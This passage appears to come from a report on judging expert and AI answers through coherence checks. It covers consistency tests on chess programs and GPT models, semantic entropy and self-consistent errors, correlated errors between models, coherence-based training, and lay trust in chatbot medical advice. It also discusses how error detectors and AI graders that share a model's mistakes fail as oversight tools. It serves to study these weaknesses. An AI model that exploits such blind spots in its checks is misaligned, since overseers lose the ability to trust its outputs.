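where β sets how severely to punish incoherence. A perfectly coherent student has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. If β is 10, this student's weight is about 0.18, so their repaired answers count for less than a fifth as much in the group's average.

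Karvetski and colleagues reported that repairing the forecasts and weighting the forecasters improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues reanalysed the same data, but they repaired everyone's answers before comparing the averages and scored errors differently. Weighting then reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. This is a better estimate of what coherence revealed about the students' knowledge, though it is still the best result from many combinations of formula and group size.

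The gain was largest when the related questions were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers even with dozens of other questions in between, but someone who is guessing has probably forgotten the earlier guess. If the questions come one after another, the guesser can see how the answers should add up and make them fit. A lay judge questioning an expert should also separate related questions, so that the expert has no obvious reason to adjust one answer to match another.

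Coherence on other topics was a much weaker guide. Weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped only slightly, and it barely helped when the related questions had been grouped together. The method therefore identified people who knew the answer to a particular question, not people who were generally knowledgeable. Similarly, a doctor's coherent account of a broken wrist does not show that the same doctor is right about kidneys.

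The weighting formula also gives full weight to people who are coherent but wrong. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first will answer 0, 1 and 1, which is as coherent as the correct answer. People can even give coherent answers without thinking. Collins and colleagues reanalysed a second set of experiments, in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle. Four of them answered 50% to every question, and those answers happened to be coherent. Under the harshest weighting, adding more people to a group sometimes made its estimate worse, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

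Weighting reduced the average error by up to 38.0% in the turtle experiments, but this figure is less relevant to lay judges because participants had all the information they needed, and anyone who applied Bayes' theorem to it got coherent and correct answers. Real forecasts are a better guide. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* covers nearly half a million forecasts of the 2008 American presidential election, made by about 16,000 people. Giving more weight to forecasters who seemed more credible made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than repairing the forecasts without weighting them.

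### Intelligence analysts

David Mandel and his colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts, who estimate probabilities for a living, though most were fairly new to the job. The analysts read an invented case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. They learned how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, and then estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. Half of them used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that American and British intelligence agencies recommend. It involves rating how well each piece of evidence fits each possibility.

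The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who used the technique, though that difference could have been due to chance. Reducing each analyst's figures so that they added up to 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, or by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9 points, 61% below the original error.

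Most of this improvement had little to do with what the analysts knew. When Mandel and his colleagues ran the same repair on random numbers generated by a computer, the average error fell from 33 points to 21, almost the same proportion as for the analysts. Averaging also helped the random numbers about as much as it helped the analysts, except that averages from larger groups of analysts ranked the four tribes by probability more accurately, a gain the random numbers did not show.

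Giving more weight to the coherent analysts produced slightly worse results than weighting all analysts equally, probably because coherence could reveal little about accuracy in this task. Every analyst had the same information, so none of them already knew the answer, as some of the students did about Armstrong. The analysts also needed only addition to make their four probabilities total 100%, even though getting the probabilities right required Bayes' theorem. An analyst who gave each tribe 25% would have been perfectly coherent without helping to identify the man.

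## Consistency tests on AI systems

An AI system can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions, with no memory of its earlier answers. Researchers can therefore test its consistency much more thoroughly than a doctor's or an intelligence analyst's. They can also test systems that outperform every human, even though experts struggle to grade those systems' individual decisions.

### A chess program stronger than any human

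Earlier researchers had exposed blunders by game-playing programs, with a person or a stronger program to confirm them. Fluri and colleagues managed without a referee. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
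- Making the move that Leela recommends should hardly change the evaluation either, because the score already assumes the best play from both sides.
- If the board has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting it should change nothing.
- If White and Black exchange set-ups, the prospects of each set-up should stay the same.

If Leela's scores for two equivalent positions differ, at least one score is wrong by at least half the difference. The table shows how often the scores differed by more than each threshold.

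| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Exchanged set-ups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Small differences were common but would rarely affect a game, though the large ones were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

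Anyone who knows how the pieces move can see that rotating a board without pawns gives an equivalent position, so a beginner can confirm these failures. In practice, though, finding them takes a program. At a rate of 0.09%, a person would have to try about 1,100 random positions to find one difference above 0.5, and would need Leela's score for each position in up to eight orientations. Finding a failure with forced moves would take about 10,000 positions.

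When Leela examined eight times as many possible continuations, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If that trend continued, removing 99% of the failures would require examining between 160 and 6,000 times as many continuations.

The researchers also replaced random search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies. With Leela at a stronger setting, the algorithm found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the rate for random search. It found differences above 0.05 less often than random search did (8.9% of positions, against 15.0%), so the ninefold gain applies only to the worst failures, which a judge most wants to find.

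The same checks found failures in Stockfish, another superhuman chess program with a different design. But all four checks could miss a position that a program misjudges by the same amount in every orientation of the board.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 questions about the future. Some pairs of questions asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, and others asked the same question in different words. A third group asked for quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The last group tested whether the models' answers followed Bayes' rule. Under this rule, multiplying the chance of event B by the chance of event A if B happens should give the same result as multiplying the chance of A by the chance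 of B if A happens, because both equal the chance that A and B both happen.

The researchers scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional quantity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

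GPT-4 was much more consistent on the three simpler checks but barely better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues concluded that complicated checks may continue to expose failures after models have learned to pass simple ones. That may be right, but the contrast in the table is exaggerated. Their score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two answers, so a mismatch of 4 percentage points counts as a strong inconsistency. For an event and its opposite, the sum of the probabilities has to differ from 100% by more than 20 points.

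When the researchers repeated identical questions instead of rewording them, they found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations of consistency. A person who only repeated a question would therefore have missed most of the violations that rewording revealed.

The researchers then tried to make the models more consistent by having them write the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4's strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. A developer who fixes the inconsistency that one check measures may leave the others unfixed.

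Legal decisions are harder to test because no one can find out whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended on bail. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and wrote ten altered versions of each, changing only the criminal record to make it better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the real suspect but granted it to an altered version with a worse record.

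The rule behind this test is less certain than those used in the chess tests, because a court could treat a repeat offender more gently without contradicting itself. Still, nearly everyone would accept that an extra crime should not help a suspect get bail, and a person needs no legal training to apply that rule. Passing the test shows little, however, because a model that refused bail to everyone would also pass.

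In a further legal test, a smaller model predicted whether cases showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed its decision. But when the researchers used the model's internal workings to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that fact, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped, compared with only 7% of its "violation" decisions. Access to a model's internal workings can therefore make a simple check much more powerful, but users of commercial chatbots rarely have that access.

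### Measuring incoherence in money

Because the thresholds don't match, it is hard to say which inconsistencies are worst. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) solved this by putting ten kinds of check on one scale, the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecaster.

Suppose a system gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60% chance of winning an American presidential election that one of them has to win. Suppose also that it runs a betting market with these probabilities as its prices. A trader who moves a price from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss. The trader moves both prices to 50%. If the Democrat wins, the trader loses 18 cents on the Democrat's price and gains 22 cents on the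 Republican's. If the Republican wins, the two amounts are swapped, so the trader makes about 4 cents either way.

For any forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The trader's profit is the guaranteed improvement from de Finetti's theorem, measured with a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one. The logarithmic penalty treats mistakes about rare events more severely. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite add up to 10 points too much, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 10 points too little, but the trader makes 1 cent from the first pair and about 6 cents from the second. In the second pair, the 89% forecast implies 11% for the other outcome, which is eleven times the stated 1%. An insurer would care about that much more than about the difference between 50% and 60%.

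Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 1 cent. By that standard OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite in one set of questions and 52% in another.

The researchers then asked whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. They built forecasters from eight language models and gave them questions whose answers became known between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. Some questions came from forecasting websites, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. For each check, the researchers calculated the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted error perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that inconsistency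 did not predict error at all.

| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of both fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks with conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. One reason may be that a forecaster can't pass them by answering 50% to everything. Those answers are consistent about opposites and rewordings, but they fail the check in the first row, which requires 25% (half of 50%) where the forecaster answered 50%.

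Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation reflects general ability. General ability probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models' error rates on a college-level exam predicted their forecasting errors less well (0.55 and 0.38) than the combined checks did. The study covered few forecasters and left out those that did worse than answering 50% every time. The forecasters all used models from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

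Even the correlation of 0.92 was measured across whole forecasters. It could help a lay judge choose between two systems before anyone knows the outcomes, but it doesn't show which of the chosen system's forecasts are wrong. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that will not resolve until 2028. For questions like those, a judge may only be able to compare systems.

Even if inconsistency goes with error, removing it may not make a forecaster more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a small model related questions, finds the coherent probabilities that a trader would bet on, and gives those as its answers. The program became more consistent on the checks it used, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

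This is compatible with de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees that making a set of related forecasts coherent improves their total score. Changing forecasts of 0.7 for an event and 0.5 for its complement to 0.6 and 0.4 improves the total, but if the event happens, 0.6 is a worse forecast than 0.7. A person who wants the answer to only one of the questions therefore has no guarantee of a better forecast.

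### Asking the same question again

Most people who use a chatbot will not write pairs of conditional probabilities. They can easily ask the same question again, and researchers have turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and their co-authors developed it to catch false statements that a language model makes up. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually about ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
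2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "400 mg twice a day" and "two daily doses of 400 mg" form one group. A second language program makes these comparisons.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. In the simplest version, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

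If six answers out of ten recommend 400 mg of the painkiller and four recommend 200 mg, the entropy is 0.67. It is 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning and 0 if all ten agree. High entropy is a warning that the answer may be a guess. Grouping by meaning matters because a model that reliably gives the right answer may still phrase it in ten different ways.

The method relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that don't vary. They took each model's most likely answer to a question, then randomly sampled 15 more. They called the first answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning as it.

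They counted these errors in two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the results for a large set of trivia questions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
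| Llama, 8 billion | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues describe the trend in self-consistent errors as stable or rising. On these questions, the number of such errors rose among the smallest models and then levelled off or fell. Other errors fell much faster, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of all errors. A user of the largest Llama model would meet far fewer wrong answers than a user of the smallest, but almost a third of them could not be exposed by repeating the question.

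This fits what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions, but they found the opposite tendency on the hardest ones. The effect of a model's size on how consistently it answers a repeated question may therefore depend on how hard the subject is for that model.

Users also seldom ask the same question 16 times. The number of errors that looked self-consistent fell steeply over the first few repetitions and leveled off only after about ten. Someone who stops after two or three matching answers will mistake many unstable errors for stable ones.

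Some of the errors probably came from the internet. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model repeatedly said aluminium, as many websites do, although the answer is magnesium. Another repeated error was that a new moon appears when the earth is between the moon and the sun, which is when the moon is full. Repeating the question cannot expose this mistake, but asking a related one might. If the model correctly says that the whole lit side of the moon faces the earth in that arrangement, a reader can see that this doesn't fit with a new moon. But if the model has confused "new moon" and "full moon" throughout, its answers will agree with each other.

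### How much worse the detectors become

Tan and colleagues compared ways of detecting errors using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The table shows the results for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters on science questions.

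| Detector | AUROC, other errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The science probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

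Semantic entropy's detection score drops from 0.88 to 0.46 on self-consistent errors, slightly worse than a coin toss. This follows almost directly from the definition of these errors. Their entropy is about zero, so a user who relied on entropy would trust them about as much as correct answers that never vary, and more than correct answers that vary a little.

The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that they will fail. A probe is a small program trained on labelled examples to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity. Even the probes did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the model's activity during these errors often resembles its activity when it is right. Probes are also of limited use to lay judges, because someone has to know the right answers to the training examples.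 A probe trained in one field can work in another, but the probe trained on trivia scored only 0.73 on self-consistent errors in science.

### Asking a different model

To detect self-consistent errors better, Tan and colleagues showed the answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's internal activity and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC for these errors from 0.79 to 0.87 in the example above. Larger second models helped more, and so did models from a different family.

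The idea is based on evidence that different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' preprint, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error. The published version compares the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five others and reports overlaps from 5.4% to 28.7%, the highest with another Qwen model.

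A patient can use a simpler version of this remedy by asking a second company's chatbot about the dose, but two studies suggest it is less promising because models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

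Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had no such connection. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They had to allow for the fact that good models agree simply because they are often right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them. Their index is

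(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the expected agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. Among 130 models, the index was higher for more capable ones, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason.

The figures of 9.6% and 60% are compatible because they answer different questions. Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those that the second got right, and they required the second model to repeat the same mistake every time. They also used open questions, which don't steer two models towards the same tempting wrong option. What a patient needs to know is how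 often the second chatbot repeats the first one's error, which is

(chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong) × (chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong).

Suppose the first chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and when it is wrong, the second is wrong half the time. If they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the rate from Kim and colleagues, the second repeats 30% of the first one's errors. If it also confirms 90% of the first one's correct answers, an answer on which the two agree has an 8% chance of being wrong. If the second repeated only 9.6% of the errors, the chance would be about 3%. A second opinion is worth having in both cases, but its value depends heavily on how often the second chatbot repeats the first one's errors, which the patient doesn't know.

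Different brand names are poor evidence that two AI models make independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. If a patient asked both models the same question, their agreement would be little extra evidence that the answer was right.

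Asking many models does not entirely solve the problem either. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six others, 36 models agreed on a wrong option. Such cases were rare, but a user who saw 37 models agree would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

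Some shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong. If a test's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, so it could explain part of their rising similarity. All these studies also used multiple-choice tests and models from before the middle of 2025, so they don't show how often current systems share mistakes in long reports or medical advice.

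Shared errors also distort the results when a person asks one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates weaker models, because it accepts any wrong answer it would have given, and underrates stronger ones, because it marks their right answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model answered 71% of questions correctly and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could score against the true answers, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so a lay judge who relied on the grader would have chosen the worse model.

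### Training models to be coherent

Developers can use coherence to train a system as well as to test it, which is attractive where people can't supply the right answers.

In 2022 Collin Burns and his colleagues tried to find out what a language model treats as true without telling it any answers. Their method, usually known as CCS, trains a probe on the model's internal activity so that its probabilities for a statement and for the statement's negation add up to 1. This requirement is weak because popular beliefs are about as consistent in this sense as true ones, so a probe can learn to track popular opinion instead. Consistency also doesn't show which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that gets everything backwards passes as easily as one that gets everything right. Similarly, Weiss and Shanteau's index gave a doctor who ranked every patient in the wrong order the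 same score as one who ranked them correctly.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method asks a model to label a set of statements as true or false and searches for labels that score highly on

U = αP − I.

Here I is the number of contradictions between labels, and P measures how confidently the model predicts each label from all the others. The constant α sets the balance between them. The use of P resembles peer prediction, which rewards people for reports that help predict what others report.

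One of their examples shows why P matters. Take four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label these four statements as true or false. Logic requires only that one statement in each pair be true and the other false, and four ways satisfy that. Under one of the four, honesty and cheating are the harmless options, which no single idea of harmlessness would explain. Another gets both pairs backwards. The model ranks the right labels highest because it learned the meaning of "harmless" from human writing.

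The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time. Whenever a new label contradicts an old one, the program tries the consistent combinations and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model then trains on the finished labels.

A model trained in this way was almost as accurate as one trained on the correct answers. On questions about common misconceptions, it reached 90.9% accuracy, against 92.0% for training on the correct answers and 63.0% for CCS. For checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0%. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own results, so they removed the correct answers from the data files and reran the experiment, and one of them repeated it independently with different code.

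Logic contributed less to this success than prediction did. Removing the rule against contradictions lowered accuracy on the misconception questions only moderately. But the rule was essential when the task was to choose the better of two responses to a user, because without it the search nearly always gave every statement the same label.

People and models can both answer consistently yet differ in skill. Wen and colleagues asked five people to read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which the man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other but were only 60% accurate on the test pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The model trained on its own coherent labels reached 80%. Someone who checked only for contradictions would have no reason to prefer the model's answers to the people's.

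The method works only for concepts the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues tested this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, so its choices matched it no more often than random guesses would. It could still label the poems coherently by some other standard of what makes a poem good.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines the same danger in more realistic tasks. All the methods it tests do worse when the data contains a prominent feature other than truth, and many are overconfident on questions about values. It warns that in real use, with no correct answers to compare against, such "failures could happen silently". For example, an organisation might train a system to give the most professional-sounding advice, believe it had trained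 the system to give correct advice, and find no contradiction that revealed the mistake.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why training for coherence works as well as it does. It argues that Wen and colleagues' method, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own answers all favour sets of answers to which the original model assigns a high joint probability. If so, the knowledge comes from the original training, and the search for coherence brings it out. That would explain both the successes and the limit shown by the poems. It would also mean that a misconception common in the original training data could survive, because answers that repeat it consistently may be the most likely set.

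Anthropic, where most of Wen's co-authors worked, has also tried the method on a commercial-scale system. The researchers used it to train a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers, and used those scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. But another Claude model graded both assistants, and models tend to favour others that make similar mistakes, so an independent grader would have made the comparison more convincing.

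Because the search removes contradictions between labels, a judge learns almost nothing by looking for them afterwards, as in the earlier example of a system trained to write coherent reports. Checks not used in training may still help. GPT-4 became more consistent about opposites but not about reworded questions, and Paleka and colleagues' forecaster improved only on the checks it used to correct itself. A developer could therefore reserve some checks for testing.

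Holding checks back from training may not work indefinitely, for two reasons. First, Wen and colleagues think that requiring labels to predict one another probably enforces many complicated kinds of consistency that nobody has written down, which could include the ones a developer held back. Second, developers tend to fix the failures their tests reveal, and the check then becomes part of the training. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system keep inventing checks that the first is likely to fail. An auditor with access to the system could do that, but a patient using a chatbot cannot know which checks its developer has already used.

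## Experiments on non-experts judging AI answers without help

Most people who get an answer from an AI system read it once and decide whether to act on it, and they rarely have anyone to point out its faults. Researchers have studied how well people judge answers in this situation, mostly in medicine, where patients already consult chatbots and doctors can identify wrong answers.

### Patients and medical advice

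Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). Four doctors rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers combined these ratings and classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

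They then selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and showed them to 300 members of the public in three experiments of about 100 people. Each person saw ten questions with one answer to each. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, participants judged the answers without knowing their source.

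| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. But the researchers had not selected the doctors' answers for accuracy, so comparing the high- and low-accuracy AI answers better shows whether people can detect errors. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers as invalid and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which suggests they could tell the two apart only slightly, if at all.

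Some people who accepted a low-accuracy answer may have been right to do so. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three doctors rated it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so it did not necessarily contain a definite error. The doctors also knew that an AI system had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. In another comparison, doctors who knew the source rated AI answers as significantly less accurate than doctors' answers, while six doctors who did not know the source saw no significant difference.

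GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than the chatbots people use now. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings still apply because newer models also make things up. That is plausible for readers' ability to judge answers, since a better model doesn't give patients more medical knowledge. But the errors have changed, and most of the severe ones in the *NOHARM* tests of recent systems were omissions. Shekar's participants found even the low-accuracy answers fairly complete.

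*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an August 2025 survey. The survey showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. The researchers had an AI tool write the exchanges, five of them with inaccurate advice. When the advice was inaccurate, participants disagreed that it was accurate 58% of the time (42% to 77%, depending on the exchange), agreed 23% of the time and were otherwise neutral. When the advice was accurate, they disagreed that it was accurate 14% of the time.

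The errors in this survey were probably easier to spot. Most adults know something about heartburn, and an AI tool told to write bad advice about it may make an obvious mistake. People caught the heartburn error most often and did worst on headaches and on chest pain, where a mistake could be fatal. The researchers decided which answers were accurate themselves, and no clinician checked.

Neither study recorded whether the wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants may have rejected them because of something they already knew about medicine, so the results don't show how many errors a coherence check would have exposed.

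### Length, polish and citations

People may also react to how an answer is written. Length probably explains little of what Shekar and colleagues found, since the doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40. These differences were not significant, and neither were those in emotional tone or a standard readability score. Participants still found the AI answers easier to understand, so their preference for AI over doctors may partly reflect clearer writing. One of the doctors' replies, for example, misspelled circulation as "circulaiton". Writing style matters less for the comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, since the same model wrote both.

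Outside such experiments, AI answers are often much longer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, the median length was 77 words for doctors' answers and 186 for a chatbot's. Evaluators at every level of experience recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers as AI-written, whereas Shekar's participants could only guess which answers were. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, notes that AI answers tend to be longer and that people often judge them more complete than doctors' answers. Studies that do not control for length cannot show whether people prefer AI answers for their content or just for their length.

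Denecke and Gabarron also tried to study tone. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and tone had little influence on their judgments. But the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and they showed everyone the exchanges in the same order, so they could have missed a small effect of tone.

Citations may influence even experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 92% of the time if it had no citation and only 35% of the time if it had one. Physicians who had been wrong also adopted the model's correct answer more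 often when it had a citation (77% of the time, compared with 34% without). Answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians rated the answers' accuracy and logical consistency. The laypeople rated only whether the answers were trustworthy, easy to understand and useful for deciding what to do. If they had also rated consistency, which laypeople might be able to judge, the researchers could have compared the two groups' ratings.

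A better-controlled experiment, which none of the studies above ran, would use several versions of one answer, all equally long and well written. One version would be correct, another would contain an error that contradicts a later sentence, and another would repeat the error consistently. If people rejected the contradictory version more often than the consistent one, the contradiction would be the reason.

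### Contradictions in chatbots' answers

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at whether people notice when a chatbot contradicts itself. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, and two analysts then reviewed both the answers and the evaluations. All five were academic researchers in communication technology on the study's own team. They knew more about AI than most users but had no special knowledge of many of the topics, such as bus passengers' rights.

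The evaluators worked through 23 questions in three rounds. One question asked for help planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, then added that the trip could only be in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. A reader could see that the suggestions were useless without knowing anything about Japan. According to the paper, the evaluators rarely reported misplaced information of this kind.

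In another answer, DeepSeek planned a journey to a meeting. It allowed spare time to reach the departure station but none between arriving and the start of the meeting. The evaluators mostly rated the answer positively.

The last round included questions about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat's answer gave May 2025 as the date UNESCO adopted the charter. Gemini's answer was correct that there was no such charter, but it also listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues count this list as an error that all three evaluators missed. That is debatable, because a reader who learns that the charter does not exist might reasonably welcome related information. Le Chat's invention is a much clearer error, but a reader would need to search for the charter to discover it.

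Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had difficulty detecting logical contradictions and gave too much credit to long answers with many references. They don't report how many contradictions there were or what share the evaluators missed, so their result can't be compared directly with the result for the heart failure article. Length, references and quality also varied together. For example, Gemini answered a question about delayed buses in 1,551 words and Le Chat in 386, but the answers also differed in content.

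In the same paper, evaluators who were asked to rate consistency confused it with other criteria, including whether one statement followed from another. Their scores often seemed to reflect their overall impression of the answer.

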